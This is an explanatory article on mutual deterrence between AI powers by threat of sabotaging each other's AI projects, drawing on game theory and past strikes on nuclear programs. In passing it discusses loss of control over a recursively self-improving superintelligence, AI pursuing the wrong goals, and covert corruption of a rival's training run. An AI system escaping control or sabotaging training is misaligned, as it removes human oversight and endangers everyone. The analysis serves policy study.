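# Escalation Risks and Off-Ramps When AI Powers Deter Each Other by Threat of Sabotage

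## What is deterrence by threat of sabotage between AI powers?

Deterrence by threat of sabotage is a proposed relation between states that compete in artificial intelligence. Each state threatens to sabotage any AI project that looks likely to give one country command over the rest. Each expects the same treatment in return, so none starts such a project. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) introduced the best-known version, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in March 2025. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit. Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang then ran the data company Scale AI. A "maiming attack", their term for the threatened act, is anything that disables or degrades a rival's AI project, from hidden tampering to a missile strike.

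The name deliberately echoes mutual assured destruction, the Cold War nuclear standoff. The two states that matter most here, the United States and China, both have nuclear weapons. Evaluating a plan that depends on their readiness to sabotage each other's most valuable machines therefore also means weighing the chance of a war between them.

### What the rivals fear

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches humans at most cognitive tasks, though definitions differ over which humans it must match. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) requires performance at least as good as that of the most competent people, while *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), requires only human-level performance on a wide variety of tasks. A few researchers maintain that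 AGI already exists, and whether they are right depends partly on the definition. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds humans at nearly all cognitive tasks.

A country might get from the first to the second through an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems do AI research without humans and each generation builds the next. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine 10,000 copies of an AI that does world-class research at 100 times human speed, which on paper equals the labor of a million researchers. Their argument requires far less, because a tenfold overall speedup would already fit a decade of AI development into a year.

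The ultimate prize is a "strategic monopoly", a position so strong that one state could disregard its rivals' nuclear deterrents and dictate terms. A state with only "subnuclear dominance" might have a cyberweapon that can destroy a country's infrastructure in a single attack, but it would still have to fear that country's missiles. A strategic monopoly would require more, such as sensors that reveal every submerged submarine, a way to find every mobile launcher, or a missile defense that stops whatever survives a first strike.

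The political scientist James Fearon, whom Rendall and colleagues cite, argues that countermeasures could thwart such weapons and that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome them. CNAS adds that a state that builds AGI still has to turn it into wealth and military power, and may sometimes fail. These are good reasons to doubt that a monopoly would follow quickly, but weaker reasons to expect calm, because governments act on what they fear. Rendall and colleagues think that worries about a first strike could make states quick to use force in a crisis, even if the worries were unjustified.

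### Where AI stands in late 2026

No country has publicly shown a full recursion, but AI coding agents already play a crucial part in AI engineering, which Rendall and colleagues think is arguably an early stage of one. In April 2026, CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could solve 71% of a set of difficult hacking challenges and 96% of a well-known set of hard science questions. Newer models have since overtaken it. In a 2023 survey, 2,778 experts gave even odds that AI would outperform humans at nearly all tasks by 2047, but many people now expect AGI within ten years.

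American models lead Chinese ones by roughly seven or eight months. CAISI estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro, then the strongest Chinese model it had tested, was about eight months behind the frontier. CFR's *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* reports that DeepSeek itself acknowledged a gap of three to six months. CAISI's estimate deserves more weight because it fixed its list of benchmarks in advance and included tests that are not public, while DeepSeek chose its own benchmarks. CAISI (2026) judged GLM-5.2, a later Chinese model released in June 2026, similar overall to an American model from the previous December. The research group Epoch AI finds an average lag of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to fourteen. CAISI's trend line covers only publicly released models. A rival would worry most about the models a laboratory keeps in-house, where the gap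 is unknown.

The gap in computing power is much greater. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, counting the chips China makes itself. Similarly, the China analyst Dan Wang gives the United States a sevenfold advantage in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*. Huawei's data center in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026. Smuggling makes up some of the shortfall, and Epoch AI's median estimate is that smuggled chips came to about a third of China's total through 2025.

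It is unclear whether China is racing for AGI. CNAS finds that AGI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing but is not the guiding goal it is in Silicon Valley. If AI began autonomously developing better AI tomorrow, this would most likely start in America.

### How deterrence works

Deterring someone means making an act look worse to them than not doing it. This can mean convincing them that the attempt will fail, as with a bank vault (deterrence by denial), or that they will be punished for it afterwards, as with a prison sentence (deterrence by punishment). Either way, the threat must be credible, meaning the other side believes that the threatener can and would carry it out. The other side must also believe that holding back will keep it safe, since a state that expects an attack whatever it does has no reason to hold back.

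Mutual assured destruction (MAD) deters attack by threatening punishment. It depends on a secure second strike, the ability to retaliate devastatingly after absorbing a first attack, so nuclear powers hide missiles in submarines and move launchers around. Anything that weakens this ability, including the other side's defenses, endangers the peace. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited their missile defenses and so kept each vulnerable to the other's retaliation.

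Strategists call a crisis stable when neither side would gain by striking first. But if either country could destroy the other's missiles on the ground, both would have a reason to strike first, and each would know that the other did too.

A state may attack first to preempt or to prevent. A preemptive attack responds to an attack the state believes is imminent, such as when it sees the enemy fueling its missiles. A preventive attack aims to stop a rival from becoming stronger later. Bertrand Russell, usually a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and in the early 1960s the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear program. Governments find preemption much easier to defend, both publicly and legally, and tend to call their attacks preemptive even when the threat is years away.

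### The argument for MAIM

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a rival's superintelligence project threatens a state's survival whether or not the rival keeps control of it. A rival that controls a superintelligence can do as it likes with everyone else. If it loses control, everyone is in danger, including the rival's allies. They regard loss of control as the likely result of a full-speed recursion, because present safeguards are only partly reliable and nobody can safely test the later stages in advance. Because both outcomes are intolerable, a government watching the project wants it stopped even if it can't tell which one is coming.

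The rival also cannot remove the threat of sabotage by offering assurances. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a September 2025 reply to critics, Hendrycks and Khoja remark that Russia would not be reassured by an American promise that a superintelligence was only for peaceful purposes.

The next premise is that stopping the project is fairly easy. Advanced AI needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in buildings so large and hot that putting them underground would be very hard. Security at most laboratories is lax, and a powerful state could block the fragile supply chain behind the best chips for months or years. States therefore have both a motive and the means, and Hendrycks and colleagues infer that they will threaten to disable any project they find intolerable. Because one sufficiently alarmed rival is enough, a government that wants a monopoly must assume that someone will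 disable its project before completion, so it holds back. Hendrycks and colleagues hope the result will be a stalemate that postpones superintelligence.

Critics dispute each step of this argument. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, two of the critics whom Hendrycks and Khoja answer, question whether any state could gain a decisive lead when the United States and China are only months apart. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a recursion would let the leader make far more progress each month. With a tenfold speedup, a seven-month head start would yield nearly six years' worth of progress at the old pace. But the speedup is a guess, and much of the argument depends on it.

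### How MAIM differs from mutual assured destruction

Whereas MAD deters a nuclear attack with the threat of retaliation, MAIM deters a state from building superintelligence with the threat of a response before that state has attacked anyone. Hendrycks and Khoja therefore call the response preemption and compare it to American action against Iran's nuclear program. Strictly speaking, most maiming attacks would be preventive, and the March paper's abstract uses the phrase "preventive sabotage." They would count as preemptive only if one agrees that a nearly finished superintelligence is itself an imminent attack.

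MAIM is thus mainly deterrence by denial. Rivals would leave their AI projects open to attack, whereas nuclear rivals leave their cities open to attack and keep their missiles safe. No one would need a second strike. Hendrycks and Khoja add that the victim need not know who carried out the sabotage, since the prospect of it can discourage a project whoever is responsible.

Iskander Rehman of the research organization RAND and his colleagues have pointed out a weakness in denial, however. A state that loses its AI project to sabotage ends up in much the same place as one that gives it up, so it has little reason not to try. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that protecting a project takes money from research, and that a state reveals its intentions if it fortifies its data centers while refusing inspection. They also allow that a state might race anyway, in which case the threat could still slow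 it down or push it toward less dangerous methods. This answer seems fair for a government that weighs those drawbacks, but it is less convincing for one that expects to lose everything by coming second.

Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) would exist alongside mutual assured destruction (MAD). A government that had just lost a data center to a rival's attack would still have its nuclear arsenal, and it would now have a reason to retaliate.

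### A description and a recommendation

Hendrycks and colleagues make two independent claims about MAIM. The first is that it "already describes the strategic picture" among AI superpowers, with no treaty required. The second is that governments should maintain it, because it could otherwise unravel into a wider conflict.

The description is the weaker of the two. In the same paper they write, more cautiously, that states are "already approaching" such a dynamic, and that the stalemate depends on states recognizing their position. Six months later Hendrycks and Khoja described the default as "unstructured preemption", which sounds much less stable. They have good grounds for saying that intelligence agencies routinely spy on rivals' technology and prepare to disrupt it, but preparing an attack in secret does not deter anyone. In August 2026 CNAS was still advising Washington to hold an exercise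 to test when and how it might intervene to stop China from developing AGI, which would be odd advice if both governments already took the threat for granted.

The recommendation includes measures to maintain deterrence. States would spell out the escalation ladder, the ordered list of hostile actions from espionage up to physical strikes and beyond, and make it common knowledge that they are ready to sabotage each other's AI projects. They would improve their cyberattacks on AI projects so that they don't need missiles, build large data centers far from cities, and agree not to fortify them. They would also stop the smuggling of AI chips to rogue actors. Inspections would help them tell a dangerous project from a data center that only serves consumers, and AI systems might eventually do the inspecting without revealing secrets. Hendrycks and colleagues also mention joint off-switches, and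 Hendrycks and Khoja add continuing talks about red lines, the acts or capabilities that would trigger a response.

The standoff is meant to buy some years, not to last for decades. The hope is that during a period of détente, the powers could allow a slow recursion under joint supervision, with an agreement to share the benefits. Getting that far depends on whether a state can make a believable threat of sabotage, and keep it believable, without causing the war it wants to avoid. It also depends on what would stop the conflict from escalating if someone does attack a data center.

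## Why would a state close to an AI lead be exposed to attack?

War is wasteful because the two sides could have agreed beforehand to whatever division they end up with, and avoided the losses from fighting. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) gives two main reasons why sensible governments fight anyway. Sometimes each side hides its true strength or resolve because bluffing helps in bargaining. At other times both sides know each other's strength and resolve, but neither can trust the other to keep a bargain. Political scientists call this lack of trust a commitment problem, and it can give a state a reason to attack a rival that has so far done nothing to it.

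### Promises that the stronger side can break

Suppose a state is about to become much stronger than its rival. It doesn't want a war now, while the rival can still hurt it, so it promises to be generous later. Once it is stronger, though, it will be able to demand more, and no court or police force can make it keep its promise. The rival can foresee this and may fight while it still has a chance, even though a binding promise would have left both better off.

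Fearon's argument doesn't require either government to be greedy or misinformed. He assumes that both agree about who is stronger, know how that will change, and want to avoid the losses of war. The declining state fears "the peace it will have to accept" once its rival has grown, even if it doesn't expect an invasion. He argues that German leaders ran serious risks in 1914 partly because Russia was getting stronger and would have pushed harder in the Balkans, even if it never attacked anyone. Russia could have promised restraint there, but Austria would have had no way to enforce the promise. Fearon doubts that this fear caused the war by itself, but thinks it made Berlin more willing to risk one.

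In *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), the political scientist Robert Powell worked out how large a shift in power must be to cause war. A rising state can offer its rival everything at stake today. It can also promise a share of what is at stake in the future, but the rival will believe the promise only if it leaves the rising state at least as much as it could later win by force. If the whole offer is worth less to the rival than fighting now, the rival fights. War therefore follows when power shifts by more in one round of bargaining than the two sides would save by keeping the peace. For instance, if a war would destroy a fifth of what is at stake and both states care a great deal about the future, a shift of more than 25 percentage points in the chance of victory in one round is enough.

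The shift also has to be sudden. Powell describes a model of Fearon's in which two states bargain over territory that confers military strength. If each slice of land changes the balance only slightly, the weaker state keeps conceding land and they never fight. But if one slice contains a mountain pass that transforms the balance, the weaker state may fight rather than give it up.

### An illustrative example

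In an example with invented numbers, two states compete for stakes worth 1 in each period. Both care less about the future than the present, so they multiply the value of each later period by a discount factor, d, once for every period of delay. With d = 0.9, the next period's stakes are worth 0.9 today, and all present and future stakes together are worth 1/(1 − d), or 10.

The lagging state can attack now, which costs it c and secures a share p of the stakes from then on. If it waits, its rival pulls ahead, and an attack in the next period would secure only a share q. Suppose that the rising state is as generous as it can possibly be and concedes everything today. Attacking still pays when:

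p/(1 − d) − c > 1 + d · max(0, q/(1 − d) − c)

The left side is the value of attacking now. On the right, the 1 is today's concession, and the rest is what the lagging state can expect afterwards. By then the stronger state will offer the lagging state only as much as it could get by fighting, which is nothing if it would lose more than it gained in a war.

With d = 0.9, p = 0.5 and q = 0.1, attacking now is worth 5 − c. Unless c is very small, waiting is worth 1, because the lagging state gets only today's stakes. Attacking now is therefore better than waiting whenever c is below 4.

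If the target has nuclear weapons, much of the cost of attacking comes from the chance, r, of a nuclear war. Suppose an attack always costs 1 and a nuclear war would cost another 100, ten times the value of everything the two states are competing for. Then c = 1 + 100r, and attacking is worthwhile when r is below 3%.

| Share from attacking now (p) | Share from attacking later (q) | Attacking pays if its cost (c) is below | Attacking pays if the chance of nuclear war (r) is below |
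|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 4 | 3% |
| 0.3 | 0.1 | 2 | 1% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | never pays | never pays |

The bottom row shows that a state that loses nothing by waiting never attacks, however small its losses from attacking would be. If the lagging state's share fell from 0.5 to 0.1 in eight steps of 0.05, instead of all at once, that state would not gain by attacking at any step, because the rising state could concede enough in each period to make up for the loss. The rising state can also benefit from giving away some of its new strength. Fearon points out that European powers that gained territory sometimes let their rivals make matching gains for this reason.

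The percentages depend heavily on the assumed harm from a nuclear war. If it were 1,000 instead of 100, the 3% limit would fall to 0.3%. Real leaders may accept far greater risks than these. AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security* reports that President Kennedy put the chance of nuclear war at "1 in 3 to even" during the Cuban Missile Crisis. Rendall and colleagues cite the crisis as a reason to think a state might risk nuclear war rather than let a rival gain a decisive advantage.

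### The window before the lead

In AI, the sudden jump would come from an intelligence recursion. Long before one starts, the leader is only months ahead and its rival can expect to be in much the same position next year, so p and q are close and an attack gains little. After a recursion produces a strategic monopoly, an attack would probably fail. The leader is most exposed in between, when its project is advanced enough to frighten rivals but still depends on buildings that a missile or cyberattack could disable. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that pursuing such a breakthrough could "tempt rivals to act before their window closes".

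The danger should be greatest near the end of this window. Until then, a rival has good reasons to put off an attack, since the project may fail by itself, spies may steal the results, or better intelligence may show there was nothing to fear. These reasons weaken as the project nears completion. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, likewise worries about the moment when Washington or Beijing comes to believe its rival has almost reached superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues consider an attack especially likely if a rival could see that a recursion was already under way.

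Fast progress gives rivals less time to respond. Suppose a government needs three months to notice a recursion, agree on a response and prepare an attack. If the recursion speeds up research tenfold, the leader will make two and a half years of progress, at the old pace, in that time. A government that expects this cannot safely wait for clear evidence. It would have to decide earlier, when it is less sure what the other side is doing, and it might attack a project that was never going to succeed.

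Rivals also have a motive to attack if they fear that the leader will lose control of its AI. No promise of restraint or shared benefits can remove this motive, even if rivals believe it, because the promise only covers what the leader will do with an AI that obeys. If rivals see a 20% chance that the leader will lose control, even a sincere promise is worth a fifth less to them. Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that the hope of a decisive advantage makes this danger worse. An AI that could defeat every army would be the worst kind to lose control of, and it would probably have to improve so quickly that there would be little time to develop ways of controlling it.

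But the fear of losing control of an advanced AI also gives the leading state a reason to stop developing it. Older theories of preventive war do not include this reason, because a state that builds a new missile does not risk losing control of it in this way.

### The Manhattan Trap

Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman wrote their paper in response to calls for an American Manhattan Project for AI. In November 2024, a commission that reports to the US Congress made such a project its top recommendation. Katzke and Futerman grant two of the advocates' premises: the first state to build superintelligence will gain a decisive military advantage, and governments are well-informed, rational and concerned above all with survival. If both are true, they argue, rivals have as much reason to stop the project as its sponsors have to start it.

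Beijing might judge that a limited attack would stay limited, since neither China nor the United States would want an all-out nuclear war. Such a war would be as bad for China as an American superintelligence, but a limited attack would only have to destroy enough to remove the American lead. Katzke and Futerman think that options such as cyberattacks and conventional weapons might make an attack more likely, because a government may expect them to provoke less retaliation. They also cite a war game about an AI race in which the runners-up regularly ended up in direct military conflict.

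They see only three ways for the United States to race without a serious risk of war. Its rivals might not realize what superintelligence would mean, but then they wouldn't be racing. The United States might keep the project secret, but rivals could probably detect a project of this size from its electricity use, construction, supply chains and staff. Or China might think its own chances of winning were good enough that it didn't need to attack, but that would require a very close race, with no time to spare for safety.

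If China can steal the research, the American lead shrinks or disappears, but if security is tight enough to prevent this, China loses its easiest way to keep up and has more reason to attack. Tight security would probably also concentrate the work in fewer places, where a single attack could destroy it. Even if the project survived its rivals, its sponsors would still have to keep control of the AI and prevent whoever ran it from seizing power at home.

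Katzke and Futerman conclude that the AI race is a trust dilemma, a game in which each side prefers to hold back as long as the other does. In their illustration, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. Each state therefore does best by doing what the other does, and the difficulty is convincing both that the other will hold back. With these payoffs, little trust is needed, because holding back has the higher expected payoff for a state that sees more than a one-in-nine chance that the other will do the same.

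This conclusion depends on the payoff of 2, which reflects their view that winning a race would probably end in disaster even for the winner. A government more confident of surviving a win might prefer racing alone to mutual restraint. It would then be in a prisoner's dilemma, where each side does better by racing whatever the other does. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, also oppose a race, but they represent the view of those who support one with payoffs of this kind: 4 for racing alone, 3 for mutual restraint, 2 for a race and 0 for being left behind.

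Governments can also build superintelligence even though they fear it. Katzke and Futerman imagine that the United States is about to build a superintelligence and estimates a 10% chance of losing control of it. It also estimates a 20% chance that China will build one if the United States holds back. If the US government cares only about its own survival and considers both outcomes equally fatal, it goes ahead.

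### Games in which both sides choose sabotage

In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (RAND, 2026), Philip Root modeled the United States and China in a series of games in which sabotage is an option. The simplest is a prisoner's dilemma played only once. Cooperation would produce the most economic growth, but whatever one side does, the other does better by sabotaging it, so both choose sabotage. Root then added repeated play, the option of a preemptive strike, and "wonder weapons" that result from AGI breakthroughs. Each addition made the competition more intense and less stable.

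Repetition didn't help, even though players who meet repeatedly can often cooperate by punishing anyone who cheats. Fearon offers a reason why this might not work between states. He imagines two gunslingers, each of whom would most like to shoot the other in the back but would rather live in peace than fight a duel. However long they expect to be neighbors, neither can rely on punishing a betrayal, because the first betrayal would kill him. A strategic monopoly might likewise leave a rival unable to retaliate.

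The starting result follows from assuming a one-off prisoner's dilemma, in which two rational players always betray each other. It applies to the United States and China only if they are in one, and *The AI race is not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that they are not.

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), an earlier RAND paper, models two countries that each choose between a normal pace of development and a faster, riskier one. The model assumes that exactly one of them will develop AGI first. The countries tend to speed up if their governments believe that the benefits of being first outweigh the risks of haste; otherwise, cooperation becomes more stable. Neither country can attack, so the model doesn't show how the fear of sabotage would change their decisions.

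Root found more room for cooperation after he added dangers that build up over time, such as misuse, proliferation and AI systems that pursue the wrong goals. Katzke and Futerman also expect this kind of danger to make restraint attractive. He disagrees with them more about how much governments fear AI itself than about the reasoning.

### Would the shift be large and sudden enough?

Shifts in power big enough to cause a preventive war seem to be unusual. Monteiro and Debs (2018), in *An Economic Theory of War*, call large and rapid economic shifts "exceedingly rare". Powell, in his survey *Commitment Problems and Shifting Power as a Cause of Conflict*, acknowledges that his explanation of war seems to require a very large shift and that this may look doubtful. One reason such shifts may be rare is that a state that is falling behind can move spending from other things to its military. China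 could respond to an American lead in AI by buying or making more chips, stealing models, or building more missiles to protect its nuclear deterrent.

A lead in AI might also turn into military power slowly or, as CNAS warns, not at all. Katzke and Futerman accept that if superintelligence improved military power only gradually, other states could keep up and probably no one would gain a decisive advantage. A slow decline, like the eight small steps in the example, would give the leader time to make concessions and its rival time to adapt.

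But the history of economic growth is a poor guide to an intelligence recursion, because a recursion would squeeze many years of progress into one. The commitment problem is therefore much more serious if governments expect a fast recursion, rightly or wrongly.

Rendall and colleagues think policymakers are likely to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until they have concrete evidence of it. The researchers also find it hard to imagine either superpower going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over activity that looks harmless.

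A government that doesn't believe in superintelligence has no reason to attack a rival for pursuing it, so disbelief prevents an attack for a while. American rhetoric may be making that disbelief less likely to last. Rendall and colleagues quote President Trump's slogan "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", and Katzke and Futerman note that Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, has written of "robust military superiority" and an "eternal 1991", a reference to the year the Soviet Union collapsed. Beijing may take such words more seriously than Americans do. If a government changes its mind late, it will have less time to check its intelligence, negotiate, or try something milder than an attack.

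### Sprinting and hiding

A state that understands its rivals' fears may try to get through the period when it is exposed to attack before they can react, or try to keep them from noticing that this period has begun.

Sprinting gives rivals less time to act. It also makes the shift in power more sudden, which makes war likely in Powell's analysis, and leaves less time for safety work, so rivals have more reason to fear a loss of control. A sprint would be safest for a leader so far ahead that nobody could respond in time. But the leader can't be sure it is that far ahead until the sprint is over, and if it isn't, the sprint will have given rivals more reason to attack before it ends.

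Hiding an AI lead may be easier than Katzke and Futerman suggest. Data centers are conspicuous, but outsiders can't easily see what they are computing. A laboratory could begin recursive self-improvement on machines it already owns and keep its best models in-house. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI is much harder to count than planes or missiles, so rivals may disagree about who is ahead even without deception.

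The Russo-Japanese War of 1904 shows how secrecy can lead to war. Russia's leaders were almost certain that they would win, while the Japanese chief of staff thought the odds were about even. Fearon argues that the Japanese knew more about both armies, and might have won concessions if they could have shown the Russians how strong they were. But the Russians had no reason to take their word for it, and explaining how they planned to win would have made winning harder. A state leading in AI would have a similar problem proving its strength, since the proof might give away its methods. It might also struggle, for the same reason, to prove that it had nothing dangerous to hide.

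*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, another LessWrong essay, applies both of Fearon's explanations for war to the period before superintelligence and treats the commitment problem as more important. Secrecy would combine the two problems, because a rival that knows it could miss a recursion can't be much reassured by seeing no sign of one, and may attack on suspicion alone if it is frightened enough.

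## How likely is a preventive attack, and who would launch it?

Most governments that watch a rival grow stronger never attack it, so a motive for preventive war is a poor guide to how often one will happen. Burdette and Demelash (2025), two researchers at RAND, made the most direct attempt to judge the odds for AI. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, they analyzed three scenarios in which pressure to act early might lead to war. They concluded that war is unlikely in absolute terms, and that a state is more likely to start a war to keep a monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from getting one.

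### What would make a leader attack

Burdette and Demelash's estimate depends on four variables. The first is the expected shift in power, including how large, sudden and lasting it would be. The second is how well the preventive options would work, since even a successful bombing may only delay a rival. The third is what the attacker could lose by using each option. The fourth is whether leaders think conflict with the rival is coming anyway, either as a war or as demands they could not accept.

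The last of these can change a decision by itself. In the earlier example with invented numbers, a lagging state could secure half the stakes by attacking now or a tenth by attacking later, and attacking now was worthwhile only if its losses from the attack were below 4. The state assumed that its rival would leave it in peace if it gave in. Suppose it instead sees an even chance that the rival will force a war on it in the next period anyway, with losses of 5. A tenth of all later stakes is worth 1, so that war would leave it with 1 − 5 = −4. Waiting is then worth 1 + 0.9 × 0.5 × (−4) = −0.8, and attacking now is worthwhile if the losses are below 5.8. The state would now accept a 4.8% chance of nuclear war, up from 3%.

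*Import AI 430* (Clark, 2025) quotes RAND researchers as saying that leaders "might roll the iron dice" if they hold two beliefs. The first is that a rival's AGI will leave them at the mercy of enemies committed to their destruction. The second is that force can prevent this without setting off a general war that could destroy them just as surely. These beliefs are hard to hold together, because a rival dangerous enough to justify the first is usually strong enough to cast doubt on the second. This is probably the best reason to expect preventive wars to be rare.

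Much depends on what leaders believe, so Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, thinks that people who advise governments may unintentionally make an attack more likely by convincing leaders that AI is immensely powerful.

The low estimate also covers only war. A later version of the study, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, still describes war as unlikely, but its comparison between keeping and preventing a monopoly is about "preventive attacks". Secretly corrupting a rival's training run would be a preventive attack, even if it didn't start a war. Covert sabotage could therefore be fairly common even if the RAND researchers are right about war.

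### The winner as attacker

Burdette and Demelash's comparison suggests that a preventive attack is more likely to come from a state that already has AGI, against a runner-up still trying to build it. MAIM assumes instead that the leading state is the one in danger.

Their four variables suggest why. Before anyone has AGI, the trailing government would have to risk war over a forecast, since the project might fail or add little to its sponsor's military strength. Once a state has AGI, its leaders know how valuable it is and what they would lose if a rival had it too. They may also have better tools for an attack, such as AI hackers that can cripple a laboratory from a distance, so sabotage would work better and do less harm to the attacker.

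If this is right, the threat of sabotage is a weaker reason to hold back than Hendrycks and colleagues suppose, at least when the threat is open war. A government that expects the winner to attack the runner-up has another reason to race, because coming second would leave it exposed to attack as well as weaker. It could also avoid attack by abandoning its project, but it would then have to trust the winner not to exploit its lead in other ways.

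However, the finding only ranks two unlikely events, and the more likely one requires a monopoly that lasts long enough to be worth defending. Wildeford and Delaney's doubts about a decisive lead apply here too. A state that reached AGI seven months before its rival would have only those seven months to notice how close the rival was, decide to attack and prepare the operation.

The one good precedent for a monopoly of this kind is the American nuclear monopoly of 1945 to 1949, which the United States did not fight to keep. At first it had very few bombs, and the Soviet army could have answered an attack by overrunning Western Europe. American intelligence also overestimated how long the monopoly would last. A CIA estimate dated three weeks after the first Soviet nuclear test still gave mid-1953 as the most probable date for such a test. An AGI monopolist might have better intelligence about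 its rival, but it could make the same mistake, particularly if the rival made its progress inside an existing data center.

### What past preventive strikes achieved

Attacks on nuclear programs are the closest precedent for bombing a rival to keep it from acquiring a technology. In the best-known cases, attackers have been much more willing to strike countries without nuclear weapons than countries that had them.

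| Target | Did it have nuclear weapons? | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| China, 1963–64 | No | The United States considered an attack and decided against it. China tested a bomb in October 1964. |
| China, 1969 | Yes | The Soviet Union hinted at an attack. China agreed to border talks and kept its weapons. |
| Iraq (Osirak reactor), 1981 | No | Israel destroyed the reactor. Iraq began a larger, secret program. |
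| Syria (Al Kibar reactor), 2007 | No | Israel destroyed the reactor. Syria did not retaliate or rebuild it. |
| Iran, 2025 | No | Israel and the United States badly damaged Iran's enrichment sites. Inspectors lost track of its enriched uranium. |
| Iran, 2026 | No | The United States and Israel attacked again, and a wider conflict followed. |

The American debate over attacking China's nuclear program resembles the choice that an AI rival might face. In 1963 the Joint Chiefs of Staff drew up options ranging from sabotage and blockade to air attack. That July, President Kennedy had his envoy in Moscow, Averell Harriman, find out whether the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev would join, or at least accept, action against the Chinese program. Khrushchev was not interested. In 1964 a State Department study concluded that a small Chinese arsenal would not change the balance of power enough to justify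 an attack, and that bombing might only delay the program. That September, President Johnson's senior advisers agreed that they would rather let China test a bomb than attack without provocation. In RAND's terms, the expected shift in power was too small and the attack too ineffective. China had no bomb yet, so fear of nuclear retaliation from Beijing cannot explain the decision.

By 1969 China had tested both an atomic and a hydrogen bomb. After Chinese and Soviet troops fought over an island in the Ussuri River that March, a Soviet diplomat in Washington asked an American official how the United States would react to a strike on China's nuclear sites. Chinese leaders took the danger seriously enough to leave Beijing that October. The Soviet Union never attacked, but it is hard to say how much China's small arsenal deterred it, because Soviet leaders also had to consider a land war against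 an enormous country and the disapproval of the United States. Historians disagree about whether Soviet leaders meant the threat.

Israel's strikes on reactors in Iraq and Syria both destroyed their targets, but the strike on Iraq's Osirak reactor was less successful as policy. Iraq responded by expanding its secret work on enriching uranium, and stopped only after it lost the Gulf War in 1991 and had to admit inspectors. Some scholars believe the raid made Iraq pursue nuclear weapons with more determination than before. Syria, by contrast, denied having had a reactor. Israel didn't publicly acknowledge that raid until 2018, which made it easier for the Syrian government not to respond.

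Israel attacked Iran in June 2025, and the United States joined nine days later with bombs designed to reach buried sites. Iran fired missiles at Israel and at an American base in Qatar before a ceasefire ended the fighting after twelve days. International inspectors could no longer account for about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, close to weapons grade. Israel and the United States attacked again within a year, which suggests that the first campaign had not resolved the dispute. In March 2026 Iran bombed Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. These strikes show that a weaker military power can reach large data centers, although they were acts of war against an enemy's economy and not attempts to stop an AGI project.

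These cases are few and unrepresentative. They leave out programs that nobody bombed, including Pakistan's and North Korea's, so they make preventive attack look more common than it is. They also include no bombing of a nuclear program in a country that already had nuclear weapons, as both the United States and China do. Iran, the comparison Hendrycks and Khoja use, is therefore a poor guide to what the United States and China would do about each other's AI projects.

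Nuclear weapons do not prevent every attack. India bombed Pakistani air bases in May 2025, and Ukraine destroyed Russian strategic bombers on the ground a few weeks later. Both attackers were already in an armed conflict, which is different from starting one over a rival's research, but the attacks show that governments sometimes expect a nuclear-armed enemy to absorb a limited strike. The United States and Israel used secret sabotage to delay Iran's nuclear program with the Stuxnet computer worm. A government competing in AI that wanted to avoid open war might prefer this approach to an air strike like the one on Osirak.

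### Would nuclear weapons still protect a country?

Past restraint is reassuring only if nuclear deterrence survives AGI. In *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, Goldstein and Salib (2025) credit the certainty of a second strike with keeping the United States and the Soviet Union out of total war, and ask whether AGI will end that certainty. If it does, a trailing state would have much more reason to fear losing the race, because the winner could attack it with much less risk of retaliation.

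*The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) is a collection of essays from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania. In it, Fearon argues that even a country with an enormous economic and conventional military advantage from AGI could not safely invade a nuclear-armed peer. To disarm its rival, the attacker would have to destroy nearly all the rival's nuclear weapons at once, or stop nearly all those that survived. It could never rehearse either task under real conditions, so it could not be sure that its plan would work the first time. Meanwhile, the defender could deploy decoys, move its launchers at random, disconnect its command systems from outside networks, or find other ways to deliver its bombs. Fearon worries more that AGI will help small groups make biological and chemical weapons or undermine societies from within.

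If he is right, an attack is less likely for two reasons. The loser of the race would still have a deterrent, so losing would be bearable, and the leader would have one too, so attacking it would remain dangerous. But such a deterrent protects a country against invasion and annihilation much better than it protects a single building. A government might accept that it could never disarm its rival and still believe it could get away with wrecking a data center.

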